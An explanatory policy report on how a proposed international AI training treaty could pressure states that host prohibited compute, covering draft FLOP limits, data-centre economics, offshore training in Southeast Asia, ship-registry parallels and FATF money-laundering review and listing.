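# Pressuring states that become havens from an AI treaty

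## What an AI haven is and which pressures are available

An AI haven is a state or territory hosting AI work that an international agreement prohibits or places under supervision. Its government may know about the work or may have failed to check. As with tax havens, the label depends on other countries' rules. A country without an income tax is a tax haven only because other countries have one. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the training of AI systems, so strictly speaking there are no AI havens yet, and any claim about them is a proposal or an inference. The evidence on how governments respond to this kind of pressure comes from older campaigns, mainly on money laundering, tax, nuclear exports and offshore data hosting.

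The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and contains a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. To explain why a single gap matters, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimate the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025. Whatever the exact times, the worry depends on whether the prohibited work can move to a country without the prohibition, which depends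 on what the work physically requires.

### Compute and the draft agreement's limits

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them against data until the model performs well. The computing power used to train or run models is called compute. Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues express any collection of AI chips in "H100-equivalents". Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit.

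Under the draft agreement, parties may not conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can monitor.

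The limit of 16 makes sense only alongside the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore enter the supervised range in about a week, but would find a forbidden run impractical. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed per chip, 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, would complete a 10^24 run in a week. That price excludes the building and electricity, but plenty of companies and small governments could afford it.

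During training, the chips in such a cluster constantly exchange intermediate results over links much faster than ordinary internet connections, so developers put them close together, with a heavy power supply and cooling. The state where the building stands is the host state, whoever owns or rents the machines. Its police can enter the building, and its customs officers could have inspected the hardware on arrival. The owner, staff and hardware can easily be in different countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. If the work is prohibited research, their draft makes each of the three states responsible for stopping its own part.

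The same authors judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The $50 million cluster is near the size at which foreign governments start to have trouble finding it. The host government can find it much more easily, because it can require owners to register their chips, check distributors' sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police. An agreement with limits this low therefore needs host governments to do much of the searching, which is the main reason to try to change their conduct instead of just watching them.

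The thresholds have weaknesses, most of which the draft acknowledges. Limits on what a model can do would be preferable, according to the draft, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, whereas FLOP can be counted. The draft describes its numbers as guesses. They are also strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A fixed threshold would also allow more capable models over time. On the estimate the draft uses, better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year, so a run at the threshold one year after the draft would match a run three times as large when it was written. To hold capabilities steady, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limits or stop the research behind the improvement, which is why the draft includes restrictions on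 research. It also restricts work on decentralised training, which would let developers spread a run over many small sites. If that became practical at scale, the idea of a host state would be much less useful.

### Four kinds of haven

Governments end up hosting prohibited work for different reasons, and a response that suits one of them may be useless or unfair for another.

A party to the agreement may cheat by sheltering a forbidden run, perhaps in a military facility. The coalition has the most options in this case because the government consented to the procedures when it joined. Under the draft agreement, another party can raise a concern, which the accused government must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer does not settle the matter, the coalition's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused government has 24 hours to open the site.

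A party may also be too weak to enforce what it signed. The draft gives every party 120 days to find, inventory and consolidate all clusters above the limit. A government with few inspectors and poor import records could miss one unintentionally and would still be in breach. It could also face a more serious accusation, because the draft treats unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, with no need to prove intent. That presumption is reasonable for a developer, who knows how many chips are running, but it is a poor guide to what the government intended. Such a state needs money, training and visiting inspectors, and a penalty would leave it with even fewer resources for enforcement.

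Some states that never joined the treaty would host data centres without asking what the customers do inside, and they would break no promise by doing so. Changing this may cost little if all it takes is a registration law that somebody else helps to write and pay for.

Other non-parties might advertise and sell their lack of rules to developers who cannot lawfully train elsewhere. This is the hardest case, because the agreement itself creates the demand. The more strictly other countries apply the limit, the more developers should be willing to pay to train in a country without one. Any pressure has to outweigh that income.

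These categories overlap in practice. Officials in a weak government may take money to keep it weak, and a party can become a non-party by withdrawing, though the draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. Satellite images also can't show whether a government is hiding an undeclared cluster or doesn't know about it. Inspectors would have to establish what officials knew, which will be harder than counting chips.

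Pressure on a haven also depends on the treaty's voting rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could block action against a haven it was on good terms with. An alternative version on the website If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same training limits but has a council of 15 states that can approve an inspection by majority vote. No single state could then block an inspection, though it is far from clear that the United States or China would accept being outvoted.

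### Why outsiders have to be persuaded, paid or pressed

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A non-party that hosts a run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore not violate an AI agreement, however dangerous the run. But the parties can bind themselves in their dealings with outsiders. In the draft, they promise not to obstruct one another's reasonable efforts to dissuade non-parties, and not to sell AI chips to non-parties.

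Havens can remain even when nearly every state joins a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired them, and North Korea joined and then left.

There are partial ways around the need for consent. The United Nations Security Council can impose measures that all UN members must carry out. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test, although the country had already withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But any of the five permanent members can veto these measures. A state can also accept obligations through a side arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and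 colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Covering Taiwan would be important because it makes most of the world's AI chips.

They think a coalition that includes both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions in reserve. This forecast may be right, and the best available test of it is how states have behaved under similar pressure before.

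### The pressures, from mildest to harshest

The mildest pressure is review, in which experts from other states examine a country's laws and how well it enforces them, and report the gaps. Public listing goes further by naming the countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes such lists. Loss of supplies means that the states controlling an essential input, chiefly AI chips, stop selling it to the haven. Loss of markets means that participating states restrict their ordinary trade with the haven, including trade in goods unrelated to AI. Sanctions, the harshest of the five, freeze assets, refuse visas or cut off financial dealings until the government changes its policy.

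Scher and colleagues place trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before any use of force, which their draft permits as a last resort.

However, the severity of a pressure is a poor guide to its usefulness. A 1,600-chip cluster can complete a forbidden run in a week, and a review, listing or trade measure is unlikely to change a government's mind that quickly. These pressures act on standing policy, such as whether a government keeps a register of large clusters or licenses a data centre whose owner won't name the customers. Withholding chips, by contrast, can work before any run begins, provided that the haven has not already stockpiled them.

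### What exists in December 2026

States have so far produced talks, declarations and new institutions, but no binding limit on training. The United States and China, the two governments that the draft depends on, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The presidents' summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

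China has meanwhile founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement is a treaty, but the aims reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are cooperation, governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and do not include a ceiling on training.

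The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country, and an international scientific panel. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to go further and develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks. Such baselines could one day include a training limit.

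Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. Under the draft agreement, any pool above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and a country would have to join the agreement before it could own such a pool.

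## What a state gains by hosting prohibited or unregulated computing

Before a coalition chooses how to pressure a haven, it has to estimate the gains from hosting that the pressure must outweigh. The host sells land and electricity, taxes the operator, charges for permits and gains jobs, and a state fund may own part of the site. These gains are easy to price. Access to the models that a tenant trains and protection by the tenant's home government are harder to value. The available figures come from lawful data centres. A haven would earn the same ordinary income, plus whatever extra a developer would pay to escape the rules.

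### Revenue from a 100-megawatt site

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They assume the site rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at $10 an hour each and that the chips are busy 70% of the time. The site would take in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Each chip would earn about $5,100 a month, which implies roughly 39,000 chips.

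That number can be checked against the power supply. In the model, cooling and other overheads use about 13 of the 100 megawatts, and the AI servers use 90% of the rest, which is 78 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about the same ratio in December 2025, with an estimated 100,000 of these chips and more than 200 megawatts.

This site is enormous by the standards of the draft treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the site could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, even if each chip counted as only one H100. The largest cluster in March 2026 drew about ten times as much power, so the site is modest by industry standards.

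Rental prices change quickly, so the revenue is less certain than the number of chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median posted price of a B200, a chip of the same generation, at $7.99 an hour in November 2026. The example site would sell about 239 million chip-hours a year, worth $1.9 billion at that price and $2.4 billion at $10. Customers who commit for longer usually pay less. For the newer B300, the median price was $5.02 reserved and $9.32 without a commitment. At $5 an hour, the site would earn $1.2 billion a year.

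Revenue may also fall as the chips age. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the operator replaces its chips every four years, and expect that revenue could drop to tens of millions of dollars a month before then. Recent prices give limited support to that forecast. Sarı's median hourly price for chips released mainly between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, although the listings used to calculate it changed over that time.

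### How much stays in the country

Most of this money leaves the host state again, because the state does not make the chips and seldom owns the site. Estimating how much leaves starts with the cost of construction. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates building costs in more than 4,000 regions. Excluding servers and chips, the average is about $9.60 per watt of computing equipment when developers can choose favourable sites worldwide. At that rate, the building, cooling and electrical systems for the example site, which has 87 megawatts of computing equipment, would cost about $840 million.

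Computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of total capital cost in the two breakdowns that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so it would cost between $2 billion and $3.3 billion. The table uses an equipment cost of $2.6 billion, spread over four years, and the November rental price. The tax rate and the figure for wages, repairs and insurance are assumptions made only to complete the calculation.

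| Item | $ million a year | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental revenue | 1,910 | The operator |
| Computing equipment, over 4 years | 650 | Mostly foreign suppliers |
| Building and its systems, over 15 years | 56 | Foreign suppliers and local builders |
| Electricity, 876 gigawatt-hours at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 44 | The host's power company |
| Wages, repairs and insurance | 60 | About 15 to local staff |
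| Profit before tax | 1,100 | |
| Tax on profit at 15% | 165 | The host's treasury |
| Profit after tax | 935 | The owners |

If the owners are foreign, about $224 million a year, or 12% of revenue, stays in the country, plus whatever local builders earn. Land adds only a single payment of about $34 million, around 1% of capital cost. The true gain is smaller than the $224 million because generating the electricity costs money, and a gas exporter could have sold the fuel abroad.

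Tax is by far the largest part of the money that stays in the host country, and the part that governments most readily give up. India has offered a tax holiday to foreign-owned AI data centres, though it had not yet put it into effect when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026. A full exemption would cut the amount staying in the host country to $59 million, or 3% of revenue. Even without an exemption, if rents dropped to $50 million a month before the chips were written off, the site would make a loss and there would be no profit to tax. An unnamed contributor to a report by ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, similarly warns that tax benefits may do little for the host's economy without lasting jobs, and that the revenue may arise somewhere else.

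It is reasonable to assume that the computing in most host states is foreign-owned. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48% of the projects, weighted by investment, and domestic companies operated 11%. These shares are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%.

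A government can keep more by investing. If a state fund owned half the example site, it would receive about $470 million a year as long as prices held. But it would have to put up half of the $3.4 billion, and it would share the loss if the chips lost their value early. Ownership therefore suits a rich host far better than a poor one.

### Why the same sum matters more to a small treasury

Suppose two governments, one with a budget of $500 billion and the other with a budget of $1 billion, each collect the $165 million in tax. The first could easily give up the money, which is about 0.03% of its budget. For the second, it is about a sixth of the budget, and losing it could mean closing schools. These budgets are invented, but they reflect the real difference in scale between large and very small states.

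A small government would also sell its cooperation for less. A developer could refuse to pay tax and offer a flat fee of $20 million a year instead. The fee would be 2% of the small state's budget and about 1% of the site's revenue. A coalition of large economies could pay the government to turn the developer away just as cheaply. But other small states would notice, and some might invite developers in to get the coalition to pay them too.

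Nobody has measured the most important number here, which is how much extra a developer would pay to avoid rules. The cost of delay gives some idea of the sums involved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American site one year late lowers its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double. A government that saves a developer a year of waiting could therefore charge a great deal for its permits and still be attractive. A developer who cannot lawfully train anywhere else should be willing to pay even more, up to the expected value of the model.

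The smallest forbidden run needs about 1,600 H100s for a week, which would rent for about $1.05 million at Sarı's November median of $3.92 an hour per H100. A run a hundred times larger would rent for about $105 million. Only a small part of either sum would stay in the country, so a host that accepted one small run would earn almost nothing from it except the premium. That premium might go to an official's private account rather than the treasury, in which case a threat to the national budget would not target the people who profit.

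### Returns other than money

Some governments would host AI work at a financial loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state that hosts data centres can require operators to take local partners, can run military models without depending on a foreign provider, and has more say over international rules. They compare a bloc of hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing supply would give its owners leverage if they could credibly threaten to switch it off.

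A host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil, but it has police, and the tenant cannot move its building. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks compares the host to a landlord whose tenants find it expensive to leave, since their data, their customers' systems and the trained models' parameters are all on site. This dependence would be more severe in an AI haven, because the developer could hardly complain to a foreign court if the government demanded a copy of the model as a condition of hosting. For a government that fears falling behind its rivals, that copy might be worth more than the tax revenue, and trade penalties would then have to outweigh a military motive as well as a financial one.

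A large customer can also bring protection. When the United States agreed AI deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicted that both would move closer to the United States. A haven could seek similar protection. If its main tenant were a favoured American or Chinese company, the haven might reasonably expect that company's government to use its veto under the draft treaty.

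### Which states are building

The Gulf states have both energy and capital. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the 2025 deals included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the UAE, and more than $80 billion of investment between Saudi and American companies. SemiAnalysis forecast over 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the Middle East by 2030.

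There is only weak evidence for the usual explanation of this boom, cheap energy. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and found similar total costs, with cheaper energy in the United States. It suggests subsidies, wider business opportunities or a hedge against American delays as likelier attractions. The comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include the wait and rank the UAE first of their ten countries, 3.5% ahead of the United States in lifetime value. They estimate that a site takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, so the UAE's main attraction is speed.

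Saudi Arabia does have low electricity tariffs. Marks reports 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for cloud computing, against about 9 cents for American industry, and cites a Saudi research centre's estimate that this cuts the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%. That estimate is hard to believe for a site full of expensive chips, because in the example above the lower tariff saves about $37 million a year, less than 5% of yearly costs. The estimate is more plausible for an empty building whose tenants bring their own hardware.

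The Saudi state also pays for part of this advantage by financing data centres and new power supply. Marks notes that in a high-growth scenario data centres could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030, at which point cheap tariffs might strain the budget. Humain, the state-backed AI company, wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 by 2034. But American developers have committed most of their training to other suppliers through 2027, and Marks thinks regional demand may be too small to fill the space. Chinese companies would be the natural tenants, and Humain's promise not to build on Chinese technology does not stop it from renting to them. A government with empty data centres and debts to service could plausibly become a haven without ever having planned to. For now, the Gulf states depend on American chips, and the United States could require them to turn such tenants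 away.

States with spare power but little capital have less to bargain with and keep a smaller share of the gains, though their treasuries may need the money more. Qu and colleagues screened out locations where the cost of capital was higher than the expected return, mainly in parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe. Missing internet cables were a much smaller problem. In the worst-connected regions, including sub-Saharan Africa, new links add up to about $0.18 per watt, or $16 million for the example site. Even a state with enough power and land therefore needs outside investment. Richardson and colleagues found that in Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, among others, all the investment they could link to American or Chinese operators was Chinese.

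India's slow grid undercuts its other advantages, such as low construction costs. The British company Colt needed six years after buying the land to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that India would move from fifth place to second if its projects finished a year sooner. Faster permits might therefore attract more investment than a tax holiday and would cost the treasury less.

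### Training that moved to Southeast Asia

Malaysia and Singapore already have data centres, experienced operators and foreign customers, and they provide the best evidence so far that AI training moves to other countries when rules differ. In 2025 TechSpot, summarising a Financial Times report, reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training some of their newest language models there. The shift began that April, when the United States tightened its limits on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The companies rented advanced Nvidia chips from data centres with non-Chinese owners, and a data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

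The arrangement was lawful, according to the report. American rules prohibited the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country could buy them and rent out access to them. An earlier American rule would have closed this gap, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main restrictions took effect. Malaysia and Singapore did not break any promise either, and it would be wrong to call them havens.

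The case suggests that large companies can move major training work across a border within months if suitable chips are available there, without moving their employees or headquarters. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it says only that portions of the training moved, so the scale is unclear. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept training at home because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions. This suggests that the others moved training abroad to get chips rather than to find a permissive government.

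A ban on training would create a different incentive. The draft treaty binds a company's home state as well as the host, so Alibaba could not escape a Chinese ban simply by renting chips in Malaysia. The Chinese government would also have to leave the ban unenforced, or Alibaba would have to move to a state outside the treaty.

### Ship registration and the sale of legal status

States were selling exemptions from other countries' rules long before AI. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the state that registers it sets the terms of registration and is responsible for safety and working conditions on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accept foreign-owned ships for a fee, and together they register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. A ship may never visit the country where it is registered, and private companies in the US state of Virginia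 run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. In an early case that closely resembles the AI problem, the owners of two American liners moved them to the Panamanian flag in 1922 so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

Registering one more ship costs a government almost nothing, so even a low fee is nearly all profit. Shipowners can easily switch registries, which limits what any registry can charge and discourages strict enforcement. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects some of the same pressure on AI rules. He argues that governments compete through regulation, that companies respond by moving to the rules that suit them, and that countries with similar interests may form clubs to limit this.

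The comparison with ship registration is limited because a shipowner needs only a certificate from the host, while an AI developer needs a working site. Foreign inspectors can also detain ships when they call at ports in other countries. A data centre stays in the host country, so foreign governments would have to act on what it imports, such as chips, and on the customers who pay for its services.

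### Why large sites rarely suit lax states

Serious AI havens may well be rare. A 100-megawatt site can use up to 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than some small countries generate. A developer could build its own power plant, but the equipment is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large gas turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. In North America, the average wait for a large transformer is more than two years.

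Investors also want a state that protects property. Marks blames unsettled law for the small number of training partnerships in Saudi Arabia, where it is unclear whose law would govern a model that an American company trained there. Prohibited work would add to the legal uncertainty, because the developer would need a government that ignores an international agreement but keeps its promises to a foreign company with no court to enforce them. A few states may do both, but many of those lax enough to take the work could also seize a $3.4 billion site once it was finished.

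War adds another cost. During the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the whole example site would cost $170 million a year, about as much as the tax it would pay. In their scenario of a prolonged war, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. A haven would face a similar risk if the coalition reserved the right to use force, as the draft treaty does.

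The places physically best suited to data centres are also mostly in countries with capable regulators. When Qu and colleagues modelled moving planned data centres away from crowded grids, Canada received 47% of the relocated capacity in their slow-growth scenario and 29% in the fast-growth one. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula were the other leading choices. These results suggest that a lax state starts with few natural advantages, although the model minimises cost and delay without accounting for a training ban, which could make worse sites worth paying for. An American or Chinese operator in a lax state would also remain within reach of its home government, which can claim authority over its companies' conduct abroad.

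These obstacles apply mainly to large sites. The 1,600-chip cluster that could complete a forbidden run in a week would need roughly 3 megawatts if each chip used as much power as those in the example. A weak state could run it on generators, and a wealthy developer could pay for it without a bank, though it would be far too small to compete with the largest lawful sites of 2026. Losing finance and foreign partners would therefore be a strong threat to a host with a large site, but controlling the chip supply would matter much more against a small hidden cluster.

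## How the Financial Action Task Force reviews and lists countries

To fight money laundering, governments have long pressed other governments to supervise private businesses on their own soil, and an AI agreement would need the same supervision from host states. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leads this campaign. The G7 group of large economies founded it in 1989, and it has about 40 members, most of them rich or large. It publishes judgements about countries, and other governments and banks decide how to act on them. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine a government or order a bank to close an account.

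### Standards that apply beyond the members

FATF's standards are a set of 40 Recommendations, which call on governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing and to require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Some duties also apply to lawyers, estate agents, casinos and cryptocurrency firms. The Recommendations are not binding in international law, so each government has to write them into its own laws and enforce them.

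Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to countries outside FATF. One, MONEYVAL, belongs to the Council of Europe and covers Monaco and much of central and eastern Europe. FATF and the regional bodies together cover more than 200 countries and territories. They use the same assessment method, which FATF (2022) also intends for reviews by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

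FATF itself decides which countries to list. None of the 18 countries and territories on its grey list in November 2026 is a FATF member in its own right. But FATF does sometimes grey-list members, as it did with Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

In June 2000 FATF published the names of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Panama and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. Its reviewers assessed 47 countries and territories outside FATF against 25 criteria written for the purpose, such as whether a country allowed anonymous accounts or refused to help foreign investigators. FATF asked banks to take special care with the listed countries. When reforms stalled in Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar, it also called for countermeasures against them. It removed countries from the list as they reformed, and removed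 the last, Myanmar, in October 2006.

By then FATF had stopped adding countries to its list. Many governments had objected that it was judging non-members without their agreement and by criteria it did not apply to its own members. The IMF and the World Bank wanted a cooperative process that treated all countries alike. When they began a trial of their own assessments in 2002, FATF agreed to hold no new rounds of listing during the trial, and it never resumed them.

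The 2008 financial crisis revived the idea, and in 2009 the G20, a larger group of major economies, asked FATF to name high-risk countries publicly by February 2010. FATF has published lists under the current system ever since. Members and non-members now face the same standards, and experts normally visit a country before they grade it. A government that commits to reforms can go on the grey list, which is much milder than the blacklist.

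### How experts review a country

In its rulebook, FATF (2024) sets out a review that takes well over a year. FATF calls it a mutual evaluation because experts from other governments carry it out. The member governments decide the order of reviews at their plenary meetings, mainly by how long ago each country was last reviewed, but also by its money laundering risk and the size of its financial sector. The current round began in 2024 and should last six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten on average. FATF amended the rules again in June 2026, so some of the deadlines below may have changed.

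A team of five or six experts, including at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement, begins with a desk review. Seven months before the team's visit, the country's government sends it information on its laws and any changes since the last review. The team marks each requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count, so a government cannot improve its grade with a bill still in parliament. Other governments can report how well the country has helped with their investigations, and the country can see these comments and reply.

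The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with officials and businesses. The experts can meet a bank or another business alone if it might not speak openly in front of officials. By this stage they have largely finished reviewing the text of the laws and want to know whether the laws work.

The experts therefore give two sets of grades. They grade the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations, using four grades from compliant to non-compliant. They also grade its results on 11 outcomes, from high to low. These outcomes include whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering and whether they confiscate criminals' profits. A country can get good grades for its laws and poor ones for its results. Grading results takes more judgement, because the right number of prosecutions depends on how much laundering takes place,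 which nobody knows exactly.

The country then comments on two drafts of the report and meets the experts to argue over the remaining disagreements. Three outside reviewers check that the grades are consistent with those of other countries, but they cannot change the grades. The report goes to the plenary at least 29 weeks after the visit. Delegates usually spend three or four hours on it, concentrating on about five disputed points.

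The plenary can change the text only by consensus. This gives the experts some protection from diplomatic lobbying, since a country that wants a better grade has to persuade every delegation. But the country can argue its case to the experts for months beforehand, and a large country with many skilled officials is probably better at this than a small one.

### From a poor report to the grey list

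By default, a country goes into regular follow-up after its review and reports on its own progress three years later. A single failing grade, for either laws or results, puts a country into closer follow-up, in which other experts check its progress. FATF refers the countries with the worst results to its International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares decisions on listing.

FATF can also refer a country to that group for refusing to join a regional body or blocking publication of its report, and a member government can nominate a country over a specific risk. Nomination is the most openly political route. The United States, supported by Britain, France and Germany, nominated Pakistan in 2018, and FATF grey-listed it that June.

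Since the current round began, a referred country also has to matter enough to the financial system. Under the criteria that FATF (2024) announced on 17 October 2024, a country that meets the referral conditions has priority for active review if it fits one of three descriptions:

- It is a member of FATF.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
- Its financial sector holds more than $10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits.

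A rich territory with three banks therefore qualifies, however small it is. Countries the United Nations classes as least developed are exempt unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or weapons financing. Even then, FATF can give them two years to make progress before deciding whether to list them. FATF expects the changes to halve the number of countries with weak administrations that it lists in this round.

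The thresholds are clear, but FATF's members can easily disagree about what counts as a "significant risk". Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wanted the change to go further and called for higher standards for the international financial centres that still handle illicit money (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

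A country under active review normally has a one-year observation period after its report is adopted. If it fixes enough of the main problems in that time, it avoids the grey list. Otherwise FATF and the government agree on an action plan with deadlines, the government makes a high-level political commitment to carry it out, and FATF adds the country to the list. The process takes at least 26 months from the first paperwork to a listing, which leaves time to pass a law and train inspectors.

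If FATF learns between reviews that a country's laws or results have become much worse, it can ask for a new report on them, for example after a court has struck down a central part of the legislation.

### What the lists ask of banks

FATF encourages its members to consider its findings on grey-listed countries when they assess risk, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. The grey list does not prohibit any transactions, and FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from listed countries. FATF also opposes de-risking, in which a bank drops a whole country or class of customers instead of assessing each one.

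For blacklisted countries, FATF calls for enhanced due diligence. In practice, a bank asks more about where a customer's money comes from and watches the account more closely. In the most serious cases, FATF also calls for countermeasures. It wants governments to make their banks end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, in which one bank makes payments for another. It also wants governments to close any North Korean bank branches on their territory and limit business with North Koreans. For Iran, its examples of countermeasures include restrictions on Iranian banks opening branches abroad and on foreign banks opening branches in Iran.

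National law can make a listing much more serious than FATF intends. According to ACCA's *High risk third countries AML obligations*, from January 2024 British law treated countries on either list as high-risk, and firms had to apply enhanced checks to customers established there. Britain narrowed this rule on 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). The checks are now automatic only for blacklisted countries, although firms must still apply them wherever they find a high risk themselves. Kenya was on the grey list throughout, so the change in British law could have affected a company there more than anything FATF did that month.

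Banks may also avoid grey-listed countries when no law requires it. Researchers have tried to measure the cost of this, with mixed results.

### Monaco, from listing to removal

Monaco had the money to reform quickly and a strong reason to do so, because its economy depends on banking, property and foreign investment. MONEYVAL adopted a critical report on Monaco in December 2022. During the observation period, Monaco changed its laws and set up a new authority that receives reports of suspicious transactions and supervises the businesses that file them. FATF acknowledged significant progress but still put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024.

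The action plan dealt mostly with results. FATF wanted Monaco to better understand how money from income tax fraud abroad reaches it, a delicate subject for a state that does not tax most residents' income. Monaco had to ask other countries more often to trace and seize criminal assets, seize more suspect property at home, and punish firms that broke the rules, including the rules on disclosing who really owns a company. FATF also asked for more staff in the financial intelligence unit, better and faster reports from businesses, more resources for judges and prosecutors, and tougher sentences for money laundering.

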